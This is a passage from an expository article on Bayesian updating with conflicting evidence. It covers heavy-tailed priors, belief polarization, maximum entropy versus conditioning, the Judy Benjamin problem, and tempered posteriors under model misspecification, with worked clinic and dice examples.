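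O'Hagan and Pericchi review theorems for cases ranging from a single observation of one unknown location to models with many locations and spreads. They write that these results "do not begin to address" models as complex as those in routine use. Heavy tails are a sensible precaution in such models, but the theorems don't guarantee that a model with heavy tails will reject the right source.

### A prior that conflicts with the data

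Data can also conflict with a model's prior assumptions. *Robustness against conflicting prior information in regression* (Gagnon, 2023) studies this problem for linear regression, which predicts an outcome as a weighted sum of inputs. The analyst has a prior distribution for each weight. This prior can be centered far from the value that the data support, or it can be so narrow that even a small error in its center causes a conflict.

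In one of Gagnon's examples, the prior for a weight has its center at 0, while 100 data points on their own suggest a value of 2. With a normal prior, the posterior has its center at about 1.6. In another example the data suggest 0.5, but the prior is so narrow that the posterior stays at about 0.15. Gagnon assumes that the data are trustworthy, so the ideal posterior in both cases would follow the data. He compares three replacements for the normal prior:

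| Prior | Center far from the data | Prior too narrow |
|---|---|---|
| Student | Partial rejection | No effective rejection |
| Normal in the middle, with *log-Pareto* tails, which shrink slightly faster than 1/z | Complete rejection | Slow and partial rejection |
| Normal in the middle, with constant tails | Rejection, apart from a small effect on the posterior's spread | The same |

The most common replacement, the Student distribution, is not enough for an overconfident prior, because its tails shrink along with its middle as the prior becomes narrower, and it ends up placing all its probability on the wrong value. Constant tails avoid this, but they never approach zero, so the total probability is infinite. Gagnon also notes that the method can't work when there are more parameters than observations.

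Gagnon proves that, with suitable tails, the posterior approaches what it would be without the conflicting priors. The proof requires enough sources that don't conflict. For example, with ten weights, three of which have misplaced priors, it requires at least 15 data points. This version of the theorem also assumes that the analyst knows which priors are wrong and why. Gagnon calls this assumption unrealistic but useful for describing an ideal resolution.

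The analyst still has to decide in advance which source to discount when the prior and the data conflict. Heavy tails protect against a bad prior if they are put on the prior, and against bad data if they are put on the errors. The choice is less obvious when a document contradicts what a language model learned in training, since either could be out of date.

### How the same evidence can drive two people apart

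Two people can follow Bayes' rule, see the same evidence and shift their beliefs in opposite directions. *Bayesian Belief Polarization*, by Jern, Chang and Kemp, gives the example of two managers, Alice and Bob, who learn that an employee scored 50 on an aptitude test. Alice knows that the maximum score is 60, so she becomes more confident in the employee. Bob assumes that the maximum is 100, so he becomes less confident. Bob is wrong about the test, but both managers have drawn a reasonable conclusion from what they believe about it.

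When there are only two possible answers and two people agree on how probable the evidence is under each, the evidence can't move their beliefs in opposite directions, because they have the same likelihood ratio. If one doctor thinks there is a 10% chance that a patient is sick and another thinks there is a 60% chance, a positive test raises both estimates.

Agreement about the test's accuracy is not always enough, however. In their later paper, *Belief polarization is not always irrational* (2014), Jern and colleagues consider a patient with one of four diseases. L1 and L2 belong to one class, and Y1 and Y2 to another, and only the class matters for treatment. A test names the right disease 70% of the time and each of the others 10% of the time. The patient takes it twice, and the results are L1 and Y1. For a doctor who thinks that Y1 is common and L1 is rare, the calculation is:

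| Disease | Prior | Probability of the two results | Product | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | 5% | 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.07 | 0.0035 | 9% |
| L2 | 30% | 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 | 0.0030 | 8% |
| Y2 | 25% | 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 | 0.0025 | 7% |
| Y1 | 40% | 0.1 × 0.7 = 0.07 | 0.0280 | 76% |

The doctor's probability for class Y rises from 65% to 82%. If a colleague reverses the numbers, believing that L1 is common and Y1 is rare, the colleague's probability for class L rises from 65% to 82%. Each doctor dismisses the result that points to a rare disease as an error and takes the other seriously. The doctors agree about each disease but not about the classes, because they assume different mixtures of diseases within each class. If they work at hospitals with different patients, both may be right about their own patients, and models trained on the two hospitals' records could diverge in the same way.

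Jern and colleagues use similar reasoning to reinterpret a 1979 experiment by Lord, Ross and Lepper. Supporters and opponents of the death penalty read one study that found that it deters crime and another that found the opposite, and both groups became more convinced of their original views. Suppose Alice is 80% sure that the death penalty deters crime and 80% sure that most experts think it doesn't. She assumes that studies find the truth 90% of the time if the experts are right, but only half the time if they are wrong, because researchers' biases affect the results. Two studies will contradict each other 18% of the time if the experts are right and 50% of the time if they are wrong. The contradiction is therefore evidence to Alice that the experts are wrong, and her confidence in deterrence rises to 88%. Bob, who holds the opposite views, goes from 20% to 12%.

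Jern and colleagues claim only that the original results can't rule out that the participants reasoned this way. They also simulated pairs of reasoners with randomly chosen probabilities, using the kinds of models that allow divergence. The pairs diverged in about 5 to 12% of trials.

In their own experiment, they gave 417 people a version of the four-disease problem. Some saw test results that should have made them more certain of their first diagnosis, while a control group saw results that should have made no difference. Among people who first had to say which test was more likely to be accurate, 43% of those who should have become more certain did so, compared with 22% of the control group who became more certain. Without that question, people who should have become more certain most often became less certain. People's priors therefore affected how they read the contradiction, but many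 didn't respond as Bayes' rule requires.

In *Polarization is Not (Standard) Bayesian*, Dorst objects that models of this kind can't explain predictable polarization. Under standard Bayesian updating, the prior is the average of the possible posteriors, so the doctor who starts at 65% can't expect the tests to raise that figure on average. Dorst argues that people's political beliefs often do move in predictable directions.

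### Evidence that the model considered impossible

Contradictions cause a more basic problem if a model treats its sources as infallible. Suppose the clinic's model assumed that both tests were perfect. A sick patient could then never test negative and a healthy one could never test positive, so a contradictory pair would have a probability of zero either way. The usual formula for the posterior is

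P(sick | results) = P(sick and results) / P(results)

and here it becomes 0/0. The posterior is undefined, and the prior is no help. The same would happen with the two temperature sensors if the model assumed that their errors never exceeded 1 degree, because no temperature is within a degree of both 0 and 10. (Any exact reading on a continuous scale has a probability of zero, but this is usually harmless, because the model can work with densities. The trouble starts when the density is zero for every possible temperature.)

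Treating perfect tests as the limit of very good ones gives different answers depending on the tests' relative error rates. If both tests are wrong once in a thousand times, or both once in a million, their likelihood ratios cancel and the probability of disease stays at 10%. If the positive test is wrong once in a thousand times and the negative one once in a million, the probability is about 0.01%. If those error rates are swapped, it is about 99%. The model therefore needs the tests' relative reliability as an input, and describing both as perfect omits it.

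Certainty about an answer is just as hard to undo. If the prior odds of disease are zero, they stay at zero after any number of positive results, as long as each result has a finite likelihood ratio.

A usable model therefore has to allow for error in its sources. If the two sensors with errors of at most 1 degree can also be broken 5% of the time, the posterior is again about 49% near 0, 49% near 10 and 2% spread widely. Dempster's rule, an alternative method for combining sources, needs the same allowance, because it too is undefined when they contradict each other completely. (No such allowance will help if the model contains no true hypothesis at all.)

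A neural classifier that predicts disease from test results avoids this division by zero because it doesn't calculate the probability of its input. If every pair of tests in its training data agreed, a contradictory pair is an input that training didn't cover, like the empty test field. The network still outputs a probability of disease, but it could be 1% or 99%.

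## How does maximum entropy compare with Bayesian updating?

Bayes' rule turns a prior into a posterior, but it does not supply the prior. A clinic that has just opened may not know how many of its patients are sick, or it may know only an average. The physicist Edwin Jaynes proposed in 1957 that someone in this position should use maximum entropy, because any other distribution that fits the known facts would build in information they don't have. *Prior Probabilities* (Jaynes, 1968) presents the principle as one step towards removing the arbitrariness from priors.

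If a reasoner knows nothing about the clinic's patients, there are no constraints, and maximum entropy gives a 50% probability of disease. If the reasoner knows that the base rate is 10%, the constraint is P(sick) = 10%. With two outcomes, only one distribution satisfies that constraint, so there is no need to maximize entropy. Entropy affects the answer only when the constraints allow more than one distribution.

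### A die with an average of 4.5

Jaynes's best-known example is a six-sided die whose rolls average 4.5 instead of the 3.5 of a fair die. Many distributions have this average. The die could land on 4 in half of its rolls and on 5 in the other half, or on 1 in 30% of its rolls and on 6 in the other 70%.

To find the distribution with the highest entropy, multiply each constraint by an adjustable constant and add it to the entropy:

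−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ + α(Σ pᵢ − 1) + λ(Σ i pᵢ − 4.5)

Here pᵢ is the probability of face i. At the maximum, the slope with respect to each pᵢ is zero, so −ln pᵢ − 1 + α + λi = 0. Solving for pᵢ gives

pᵢ = exp(λi) / Z, with Z = Σⱼ exp(λj)

This is the softmax function, with λi as the logit of face i. Each further constraint on an average would add a term to the exponent. For an average of 4.5, λ must be about 0.371, which makes each face 1.45 times as probable as the one before it.

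| Face | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.054 | 0.079 | 0.114 | 0.165 | 0.240 | 0.347 |

Jaynes supported this answer by counting, as Neapolitan and Jiang (2014) explain in *A Note of Caution on Maximizing Entropy*. Suppose that 20 rolls add up to 90, an average of 4.5. Ten 4s and ten 5s can come in 184,756 different orders. One 1, two 2s, two 3s, three 4s, five 5s and seven 6s also add up to 90 but can come in about 168 billion orders. These frequencies are close to the ones in the table. As the number of rolls N grows, the number of orders grows roughly as exp(NH), where H is the entropy in natural units, so sequences with frequencies near the maximum-entropy ones eventually outnumber all the others.

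The counting argument treats every sequence of rolls as equally probable beforehand, which is the same as assuming that the die is fair and its rolls independent. On that assumption, the high average was luck, and every face still has a probability of 1/6 on the next roll. The table is right for a roll picked at random from those already made. Jaynes asked about the next roll, and the table is right for that only if the average reflects a lasting bias in the die, which counting sequences can't establish.

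### Moving as little as possible

The original principle treats all outcomes alike until a constraint separates them. A more general version begins with any starting distribution q and looks for the distribution p that meets the constraints with the lowest *relative entropy*:

D(p, q) = Σ pᵢ log(pᵢ / qᵢ)

Relative entropy is zero if p and q are the same and positive otherwise. If q is uniform over n outcomes, relative entropy equals log n minus the entropy of p, so minimizing it maximizes the entropy of p. In *Entropy, Information, and the Updating of Probabilities*, Caticha (2021) bases the method on a principle of minimal updating, which allows beliefs to change only as far as new information requires.

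"Be maximally uncertain" therefore means "return to the prior" only if the prior is the starting distribution. For an untested patient, a model that starts from the clinic's base rate stays at 10%, and one that starts from an even split stays at 50%. (Some neural networks drift towards the class frequencies of their training data on unfamiliar inputs, which resembles the first of these.)

Conditioning on an event is a special case. If a reasoner learns that E has happened, p must be zero outside E, and the relative entropy becomes

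D(p, q) = −log q(E) + Σ pᵢ log(pᵢ / q(i | E))

where the sum is over the outcomes in E. The first term is fixed. The second is the relative entropy between p and the conditional distribution, so it is lowest when the two are equal. At the clinic, a positive result eliminates everyone who tests negative. The sick and healthy patients who test positive keep their ratio of 1 to 1, which gives the same 50% as Bayes' rule.

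Evidence can also shift a probability without making anything certain. Suppose that a nurse looks at a faint test strip and ends up 70% sure that it is positive. A rule named after the philosopher Richard Jeffrey gives

P(sick) = 0.7 × P(sick | positive) + 0.3 × P(sick | negative) = 0.7 × 0.50 + 0.3 × 0.012 = 0.35

Minimizing relative entropy gives the same result when the constraint is P(positive) = 0.7. The 70% has to be the nurse's final opinion, which already accounts for how rare positive results are. If the nurse means only that such a line favors "positive" over "negative" by 7 to 3, the probability of a positive result rises from its prior of 18% to 34%, and the probability of disease is 18% instead of 35%.

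Grünwald and Halpern prove that Jeffrey's rule is right under a stricter form of coarsening at random. Among patients with the same true test result, the nurse must be equally likely to give such a report whether or not the patient is sick. The condition fails if the nurse is more inclined to see a line when the patient looks ill.

### Kass's die

The statistician Robert Kass gave an example in which the two methods seem to conflict. A die's average roll is 3.5, so maximum entropy gives each face a probability of 1/6. Someone then rolls it and reports that the result is odd.

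| Result | Conditioning on "odd" | Highest entropy with "odd" and an average of 3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.333 | 0.216 |
| 3 | 0.333 | 0.318 |
| 5 | 0.333 | 0.466 |

The odd faces of a fair die average 3. Keeping the average at 3.5 therefore requires more weight on 5 and less on 1.

Conditioning gives the probabilities for one roll of this die, given that it came up odd. The last column describes a different die, which lands only on odd faces and still averages 3.5. The results differ because the last column applies the 3.5 average to odd rolls alone, but that average describes all the original die's rolls, and there is no reason for the odd ones to share it. If the reasoner starts from 1/6 for each face and adds "odd" as the only constraint, minimizing relative entropy gives the same probabilities as conditioning.

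The same mistake at the clinic would make the test useless, because a program that kept P(sick) = 10% as a constraint would leave the probability of disease at 10% whether the result was positive or negative. The base rate describes the clinic's patients as a whole, not the ones who test positive.

The LessWrong post *In Defense of Objective Bayesianism: MaxEnt Puzzle* discusses a similar example from a book by the philosopher Jon Williamson. A reasoner thinks there is a 20% chance that 80% of all Scandinavians are Swedes, and that if so, a man named Peterson is equally likely to be a Swede or a Norwegian. If the reasoner then learns that 80% of Scandinavians are Swedes, conditioning gives a 50% chance that Peterson is a Swede, and maximum entropy gives 80%. Williamson prefers 80%. The post objects that this makes sense only if Peterson is a randomly chosen Scandinavian. In that case, the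 reasoner should have split the 20% into 16% for a Swede and 4% for a Norwegian from the start, and conditioning would also have given 80%. The objection seems right, because the even split implies that the reasoner knows something else about Peterson.

### Judy Benjamin

*A Problem for Relative Information Minimizers in Probability Kinematics* (Van Fraassen, 1981) describes a case that is harder to resolve. Judy Benjamin, a soldier, is lost in a region divided into Blue and Red territory. Each territory contains a Headquarters Company area and a Second Company area, and she assigns a probability of 1/4 to being in each of the four areas. Before her radio fails, her headquarters tells her that if she is in Red territory, the odds are 3 to 1 that she is in its Headquarters Company area.

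The message is only about where she might be within Red territory, so it seems that the probability of Blue should stay at 1/2. Relative entropy gives a different answer. If r is the new probability of Red, the relative entropy is

D = r ln(r / 0.5) + (1 − r) ln((1 − r) / 0.5) + rK

where K = 0.75 ln(0.75 / 0.5) + 0.25 ln(0.25 / 0.5) = 0.131. K measures how far the message changes the distribution within Red territory. This change counts only in proportion to r, so a smaller r makes the whole update smaller. Setting the slope to zero gives r/(1 − r) = exp(−K) = 0.877, and the probability of Blue rises from 0.50 to about 0.533.

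| Reported odds within Red territory | Probability of Blue |
|---|---|
| 1 to 1 | 0.500 |
| 3 to 1 | 0.533 |
| 9 to 1 | 0.591 |
| 99 to 1 | 0.654 |
| Certainty | 0.667 |

The last row is what conditioning gives if Judy learns that she is not in Red's Second Company area, since two of the three remaining areas are Blue. The rows above it are harder to reconcile with conditioning. Odds of 1 to 3 would raise the probability of Blue just as much as 3 to 1, so any report except even odds raises it. Under conditioning, the possible posteriors average out to the prior, so Judy could not put Blue at 50% and also expect every possible report to raise it.

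The same problem arises in the clinic. Suppose a disease has a mild and a severe form, which a doctor considers equally probable in a sick patient. The doctor then reads in a textbook that 3 in 4 cases are severe. If she updates by minimizing relative entropy, her probability that the next patient is sick falls from 10% to 8.9%. It is hard to see why the share of severe cases among sick patients should lower the probability that a patient is sick.

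Teddy Seidenfeld, building on work by Friedman and Shimony, proved in 1986 that the problem is general. A sophisticated space for Judy would cover everything headquarters might have said in each area. Seidenfeld showed that, under very weak conditions, no such space makes conditioning agree with relative entropy in her case. Grove and Halpern later constructed a space in which each Blue area keeps its probability of 1/4, so the probability of Blue stays at 1/2. Other such spaces can give different answers. If headquarters were twice as likely to send this message to a soldier in Red territory as to one in Blue territory, the probability of Blue would fall to 1/3.

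Grünwald and Halpern extend the result to simpler messages. Suppose a message gives the probability that a patient is sick and the probability that the patient's test is positive. Starting from the clinic's figures, raising the probability of a positive test to 50% brings the probability of disease to about 26% by Jeffrey's rule. Jeffrey's rule is therefore enough for a message with exactly these two figures, but not for almost any other pair. Grünwald and Halpern prove that with two possible messages, updating by relative entropy can't give the same result as conditioning in the sophisticated space unless, in both messages, meeting one figure automatically produces the other. With more than two possible messages, the results can match, but only in isolated cases.

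Some philosophers have tried to keep the intuitive answer by using a different measure of distance. *A new resolution of the Judy Benjamin problem* (2011), by Douven and Romeijn, argues that Jeffrey's rule can solve the problem after all and gives a distance function to support it. This function is the relative entropy with the two distributions in reverse order. The part of D(q, p) that depends on r is then −0.5 ln r − 0.5 ln(1 − r), which is lowest when r is 1/2.

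Others defend the increase. *The principle of maximum entropy and a problem in probability kinematics* (2014) argues that an intuitive approach to Judy's case supports maximum entropy. Anubav Vasudevan, whose view McCutcheon (2019) discusses in *Vasudevan on Judy Benjamin*, interprets the standard answer as a form of charity in which Judy assumes that the report leaves out nothing relevant. That assumption may be reasonable for some informants, but it depends on how they choose their messages, so someone has to check it in each case.

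### Axioms and a guarantee

Despite these problems, relative entropy has serious arguments in its favor. In 1980, John Shore and Rodney Johnson proposed axioms for the updating method instead of for a measure of information. Roughly, the axioms require the method to give a unique answer that does not depend on the coordinates used to describe the problem. The answer should also be the same whether a reasoner treats independent systems jointly or separately, and whether the reasoner updates separate parts of the space one at a time or all together. Shore and Johnson concluded that only relative entropy meets these requirements.

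Caticha's later derivation uses two criteria, one of which is that systems that start out independent should stay independent if the new information doesn't link them. Suppose a reasoner starts with even odds for each of two unrelated coins and then learns that each lands heads 70% of the time. Relative entropy gives two heads a probability of 0.7 × 0.7 = 49%. Minimizing the sum of squared changes instead gives 45%. This choice of distance alone links the coins, making the second 64% likely to land heads if the first does and 83% likely if the first lands tails.

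Under the other criterion, information about one part of the space should not change the conditional probabilities within another part. In Judy's case, the two Blue areas remain equally probable, so the criterion holds even though Blue as a whole becomes more probable. Caticha notes that local information can affect other parts of the space in this way. Someone who finds the increase unacceptable could reasonably ask for a stronger criterion.

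The philosopher of physics Jos Uffink argued in 1995 that the uniqueness proofs are flawed or rest on unreasonably strong assumptions, and that a wider family of entropies satisfies the reasonable assumptions. Caticha accepts that consistency does not require preserving independence, but he defends preserving it as a sensible default for a method that should change only what the evidence requires. The axioms therefore support the method as a useful convention, but they do not prove that every rational person must follow it.

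A different defense comes from scoring. Peter Grünwald and Philip Dawid proved in 2004 that, under fairly general conditions, the maximum-entropy distribution minimizes the worst-case expected log score. The die with an average of 4.5 shows why. A forecaster who reports the probabilities in the table receives a penalty of −ln pᵢ = ln Z − λi when face i comes up. The expected penalty is then

ln Z − λ × (average roll) = ln Z − 4.5λ

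The expected log penalty of the maximum entropy forecast depends only on the die's average, so it is about 2.33 bits for every die that meets the constraint, including one that shows only 1s and 6s. Because the log score is proper, any other forecast has a higher expected penalty if the maximum entropy distribution is the true one. No other forecast can therefore guarantee an expected penalty as low as 2.33 bits.

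At the clinic, reporting a 50% chance of disease gives an expected penalty of 1 bit whatever the rate of disease. Once the doctor knows that the base rate is 10%, reporting 10% lowers the expected penalty to 0.47 bits. A doctor who suspects that most patients are healthy, but doesn't know the rate, might do better on average by reporting less than 50%. The theorem shows that reporting 50% is cautious, but it doesn't show that the doctor should believe that figure.

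The guarantee also depends on the score. If the penalty is the Brier score summed over all six faces, the best worst-case forecast for the same die gives face 1 a probability of 0.024 and face 6 a probability of 0.310, compared with 0.054 and 0.347 under the log score. Grünwald and Dawid's theory covers other scores by giving each its own form of entropy.

### How to divide up the outcomes

The starting point of 50% for an unknown disease came from listing two outcomes, sick and healthy. If the list is "healthy", "mildly ill" and "severely ill", maximum entropy gives each a probability of 1/3, and the probability of disease rises to 67% even though no one has learned anything about the patient. Relative entropy avoids this if the starting distribution gives "healthy" 1/2 and each kind of illness 1/4, but someone has to choose that distribution.

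Continuous quantities have the same problem. Suppose a doctor knows only that the concentration of a virus is between 1 and 100 units. If all concentrations are equally plausible, the chance that it is below 10 is about 9%. If all values of its logarithm are equally plausible, the chance is 50%. Caticha accepts that choosing the starting distribution can be tricky and that symmetry only sometimes helps. *The Selection of Prior Distributions by Formal Rules* (Kass and Wasserman, 1996) describes how the statistician Harold Jeffreys moved away from the idea that only one prior could represent ignorance, and towards choosing priors by convention.

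Maximum entropy also requires someone to choose the constraints. A commenter in the forum thread *The Principle of Maximum Entropy* imagines 100 die rolls, 40 of which came up 1 or 2. With that count as the constraint, the highest-entropy distribution gives 1 and 2 a probability of 20% each and the other faces 15% each. Using the average of the same rolls as the constraint would give a smooth exponential curve instead. In physics, a theory may indicate which average matters, such as the average energy, but hospital records usually don't come with such a theory.

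In a second paper, from 1996, Uffink questioned the rule that turns data into constraints by setting the expected value equal to the observed average. The rule is risky for small samples. If someone rolls a die twice and gets a 4 and a 5, the average is 4.5. Treating that as the exact expected value, maximum entropy would give a 6 a 35% probability, even though neither roll was a 6. A person who thought the die was probably fair would hardly change their mind after two such rolls.

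Neapolitan and Jiang find a problem even with a well-measured average. Their die has three sides, numbered 1 to 3, and averages 2 over many rolls. Maximum entropy gives each side a probability of 1/3. But an average of 2 only requires sides 1 and 3 to be equally probable. Each could have any probability from 0 to 1/2, with the rest going to side 2. If all of these possibilities are equally plausible, the expected probabilities are 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4. They also reach these figures by Bayesian updating as the number of rolls grows.

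Miller and Soleimani (2015) reply in *On an Objective Basis for the Maximum Entropy Principle* by returning to counting. They calculate that among sequences of 1,000 rolls, frequencies of 1/3 each are more than 10²⁴ times as probable as frequencies of 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4. As with Jaynes's die, this assumes that all sequences are equally probable, which is true of a fair die but not of one with an unknown bias. They also object that a die's frequencies settle to its true probabilities in the long run, so the possible frequencies can't remain equally likely. That is correct for a die whose probabilities are known, but a buyer who doesn't know the die's bias can still find all the long-run frequencies equally plausible.

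The disagreement is mostly about the prior. Neapolitan and Jiang suggest that a buyer might trust a die from a reputable shop as if they had seen each side come up 50 times. With that prior, learning that the long-run average is 2 gives probabilities of about 0.332, 0.336 and 0.332, nearly the same as maximum entropy gives. For a die from a novelty shop, where every combination of probabilities is equally plausible, the same average gives 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4. The two buyers differ only in their background knowledge, and Neapolitan and Jiang recommend choosing a method case by case.

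When the entropy maximum isn't sharp, Caticha recommends averaging over all the distributions that meet the constraints, rather than using only the one with the highest entropy. Each distribution's weight increases exponentially with its entropy. For the three-sided die, his formula gives probabilities of about 0.29, 0.43 and 0.29, which fall between the two proposals.

### Constraints that can't all hold

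Suppose one register puts the clinic's disease rate at 10% and another at 30%. No distribution has both rates, so a program that looks for the highest-entropy distribution has nothing to choose from. The same failure occurs with Kass's die if the roll is reported as 1 or 2, because no distribution over those two faces averages 3.5.

Applying the constraints one at a time by relative entropy hides the conflict between them, because the program ends up with the figure from whichever register it reads last, either 10% or 30%. In Bayesian updating with fixed likelihood ratios, the order makes no difference.

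Another approach is to soften the constraints, for instance by requiring only that the rate be between 10% and 30%. The result can still fall at one end of the range rather than at a compromise value. Starting from an even distribution gives 30%, the permitted value closest to 50%, while starting from a rate of 5% gives 10%.

A program can also allow some departure from each register and give each a weight. It could choose the rate p that minimizes the weighted sum of the relative entropies between p and the two registers. There are two versions, because relative entropy depends on the order of its arguments:

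| Weight of the 10% register to the 30% register | Using D(register, p) | Using D(p, register) |
|---|---|---|
| 9 to 1 | 12% | 11% |
| 1 to 1 | 20% | 18% |
| 1 to 9 | 28% | 27% |

The weights matter much more than the version. Maximum entropy does not supply them, because they express how reliable each register is. Sample sizes may help to set them. If the first register covers 900 patients and the second covers 100, pooling them gives 120 sick patients out of 1,000, or 12%. But pooling assumes that both registers describe the same kind of patient. If the second register covers only people referred by a specialist, its weight may need to be zero for the clinic's ordinary patients.

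Caticha writes that a rational agent has to use judgment before accepting a constraint, and that false information still changes the agent's beliefs if the agent accepts it. Miller and Soleimani mention a 2004 method that relaxes constraints to allow for sampling error. They think the method may be problematic when the constraints come from samples of different sizes, and in 2015 they still listed how to handle inaccurate constraints as an open problem.

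Some contradictions come from expressing evidence as a constraint too early. Suppose one laboratory reports a 50% probability that a patient is sick and another reports 1.2%. The two reports are incompatible as constraints on the same probability. But if they are the posteriors from a positive and a negative result on the clinic's test, the two results cancel, as before, and the probability of disease is 10%. To reach this answer, the program needs the base rate that the laboratories used and information about whether their errors are independent, and the two percentages don't provide either.

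## Where does the Bayesian ideal fail?

The posteriors in the previous sections are right only if one of the hypotheses considered is true. Suppose someone repeatedly tosses a fair coin, but a reasoner is sure that it lands heads either 20% or 80% of the time and starts with even odds between the two. A head is four times as probable if the rate is 80% as if it is 20%, so each head multiplies the odds in favor of 80% by 4, and each tail divides them by 4.

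The reasoner is unlikely to stay undecided after 10,000 tosses, even though about half will be heads. The odds depend on the difference between the numbers of heads and tails, which has a standard deviation of 100. If there are 5,050 heads and 4,950 tails, the odds in favor of 0.8 are 4¹⁰⁰ to 1, or about 10⁶⁰ to 1.

Each toss moves the log odds up or down by 1.386. After 10,000 tosses, the log odds are more than 93 from zero about half the time, and there is about a 98% chance that the reasoner is at least 99% sure of one of the two biases, even though both are equally wrong and chance determines which one it favors.

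*Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models* (Grünwald and van Ommen, 2014) uses this coin as a simple example of *misspecification*, where none of the hypotheses a reasoner considers describes how the data arise.

### The least-bad model

Luck matters less if one hypothesis is closer to the truth. Robert Berk showed in 1966 that, with enough data, the posterior concentrates on the hypothesis closest to the truth, as measured by the relative entropy D(truth, hypothesis). This hypothesis also has the best expected log score. If the coin's real bias is 0.6, the relative entropy is 0.105 for a bias of 0.8 and 0.382 for 0.2, so the log odds move towards 0.8 by an average of only 0.277 per toss. After 50 tosses, there is still a 6% chance that the reasoner will favor 0.2, compared with about one in two million if the real bias were 0.8.

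The best available hypothesis may still be a poor one. *Inference in the presence of model-form uncertainties* (White, Bandy and Portone, 2025) fitted a straight line to noisy data from a sine wave. As the number of data points rose from 15 to 250, the posterior narrowed around a line that could not fit the wave.

The width of the posterior can be wrong even when its center is right. *Bayesian inference under model misspecification* (Jewson, 2026) reviews this problem and its proposed solutions. It describes a 2012 paper by Kleijn and van der Vaart, which found that under misspecification the posterior still approaches a bell curve around the best available parameter value, but its spread doesn't match the size of the actual errors. For example, if a model assumes that measurements have a standard deviation of 1 when it is really 2, its 95% intervals for the average will contain the true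 value only 67% of the time, however many measurements there are.

More data can also make a misspecified model worse. If the clinic's test always gave the same patient the same result, a model that treated repeated tests as independent would give a patient with five positive results a 99.98% probability of disease, when the correct probability is still 50%.

### Harmless data that cause harm

Grünwald and van Ommen's experiments show that the posterior can also take far too long to concentrate on the least-bad model. They generated data in which the outcome depended on four inputs, and gave a Bayesian regression model up to 50 inputs to choose from. The model assumed constant noise variance, which was false in the misspecified version. There, a coin toss decided whether each data point was ordinary or "easy", with inputs and outcome all exactly zero. The ordinary points had twice the usual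 noise variance, which kept the average variance the same.

The easy points lie exactly on the true relationship between inputs and outcome, which was among the model's hypotheses. Even so, until there were about 100 data points, the model's squared error was about three times the best attainable. It also favored hypotheses with too many inputs and overestimated its own accuracy. When the noise really was constant, the same method did very well, and raising the number of available inputs to 100 made almost no difference. In the misspecified version, the extra inputs greatly delayed the method's recovery. Grünwald and van Ommen think that with unlimited inputs it would never recover, though their experiments can't prove this.

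The problem arises because a Bayesian model predicts with a mixture of its hypotheses, which can fit the data better than any single one of them. In this experiment, many wrong hypotheses make nearly the same prediction when all the inputs are zero and different predictions elsewhere, so their mixture predicts a narrow range of outcomes at zero and a wide range elsewhere. The real noise has the same pattern, which no single hypothesis can reproduce, and this is probably why the posterior favors the wrong hypotheses. The mixture gets a good log score, but its average prediction is poor.

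Grünwald and van Ommen call their setup "evilly chosen" and say that further study is needed to find out whether real data cause similar trouble. They also found severe problems with several non-Bayesian ways of choosing a model, including cross-validation, which tests each model on data held back from fitting.

### Weakening the evidence

The simplest repair is to raise the likelihood to a power η, called the *learning rate*:

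posterior ∝ prior × likelihood^η

A rate of 1 gives ordinary Bayesian updating, and a rate of 0 leaves the prior unchanged. In the example where the measurements have twice the assumed standard deviation, a rate of 1/4 doubles the width of the intervals, so they contain the true value 95% of the time. Jewson points out that a single rate can't generally give correct coverage for several unknown quantities at once.

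Weakening the evidence also slows learning when the model is right. With a rate of 0.01, the log odds for the two-bias coin have a standard deviation of only 1.4 after 10,000 fair tosses. But if the coin has a bias of 0.8, it takes about 550 tosses on average to become 99% sure of this, compared with about 7 for ordinary Bayes. A fixed rate only postpones the false certainty, since the standard deviation would be 139 again after 100 million fair tosses.

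Choosing the rate is difficult because the usual Bayesian ways of learning an unknown quantity tend to pick a rate close to 1. *SafeBayes*, which Grünwald introduced in 2012, tests a range of rates. For each one, it goes through the data in order and predicts every outcome from the earlier ones. It averages the log penalties of the separate hypotheses, instead of taking the penalty of their averaged prediction, and chooses the rate with the lowest total over all outcomes. For example, if the coin's two biases are equally probable, the averaged prediction is a 50% chance of heads, with a penalty of 0.69 in natural units. The separate penalties after a head are 0.22 and 1.61, which average 0.92. The averaged prediction has a lower penalty because it mixes two hypotheses that do badly on their own.

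In the regression experiments, SafeBayes needed about twice as many data points to reach the same accuracy in the misspecified version as in the correct one. This is about as good as one could expect, since half the points carried little information.

SafeBayes is less reliable at producing intervals of the right width. Wu and Martin (2020), in *A comparison of learning rate selection methods in generalized Bayesian inference*, tested it against three other methods. All four did well when misspecification was mild, but as it grew, SafeBayes' 95% intervals contained the right value less and less often. The best of the four, which Martin had helped to develop, adjusts the learning rate until intervals from resampled data reach 95% coverage.

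None of the methods for choosing a learning rate worked in Wu and Martin's hardest example, finding how much a diagnostic measure has to improve before patients feel better. Their logistic model gave a biased answer, and a learning rate mainly changes a posterior's width rather than its center. They solved the problem by replacing the model with a penalty on each possible threshold for the patients it misclassified.

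This is an example of a more general method, which replaces the log penalty with any loss function:

posterior ∝ prior × exp(−η × loss)

Jewson notes that a suitable loss can limit the effect of outliers, much as heavy-tailed error models do within ordinary Bayes.

Changing the loss may change the quantity being estimated. If nine patients stay in hospital for 2 days and one stays for 42, squared error leads to an estimate of 6 days, the average, while absolute error leads to 2 days, the median. The scale of the loss is also arbitrary. Multiplying it by ten leaves the best estimate unchanged but makes the posterior much narrower, so the analyst still has to choose a learning rate.

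### Rewarding a good mixture

Li, Kanagawa and colleagues (2026) note in *Overcoming Model Misspecification in Bayesian Inference of Molecular Signalling Networks* that posteriors with general losses also concentrate on one answer as data accumulate. They want a method that becomes certain only if the model is right, and build on the predictively oriented posteriors that McLatchie and colleagues proposed in 2025.

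The ordinary posterior is the set of weights on the hypotheses that minimizes the sum of two terms:

(average log penalty of the separate hypotheses) + (relative entropy between the weights and the prior)

With 5,050 heads in 10,000 tosses, the total penalty for a bias of 0.8 is 139 lower than for 0.2. The second term is at most 0.69 when the prior is even, which is too small to offset that difference, so the Bayesian posterior puts almost all its weight on 0.8. A predictively oriented posterior replaces the first term with the log penalty of the mixture's predictions. Giving 0.8 a weight of 50.8% makes the mixture's probability of heads 50.5%, which matches the data, so giving 0.8 more weight would not reduce that penalty.

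| Method | Weight on 0.8 after 5,050 heads in 10,000 tosses | Weight on 0.8 after 80 heads in 100 tosses |
|---|---|---|
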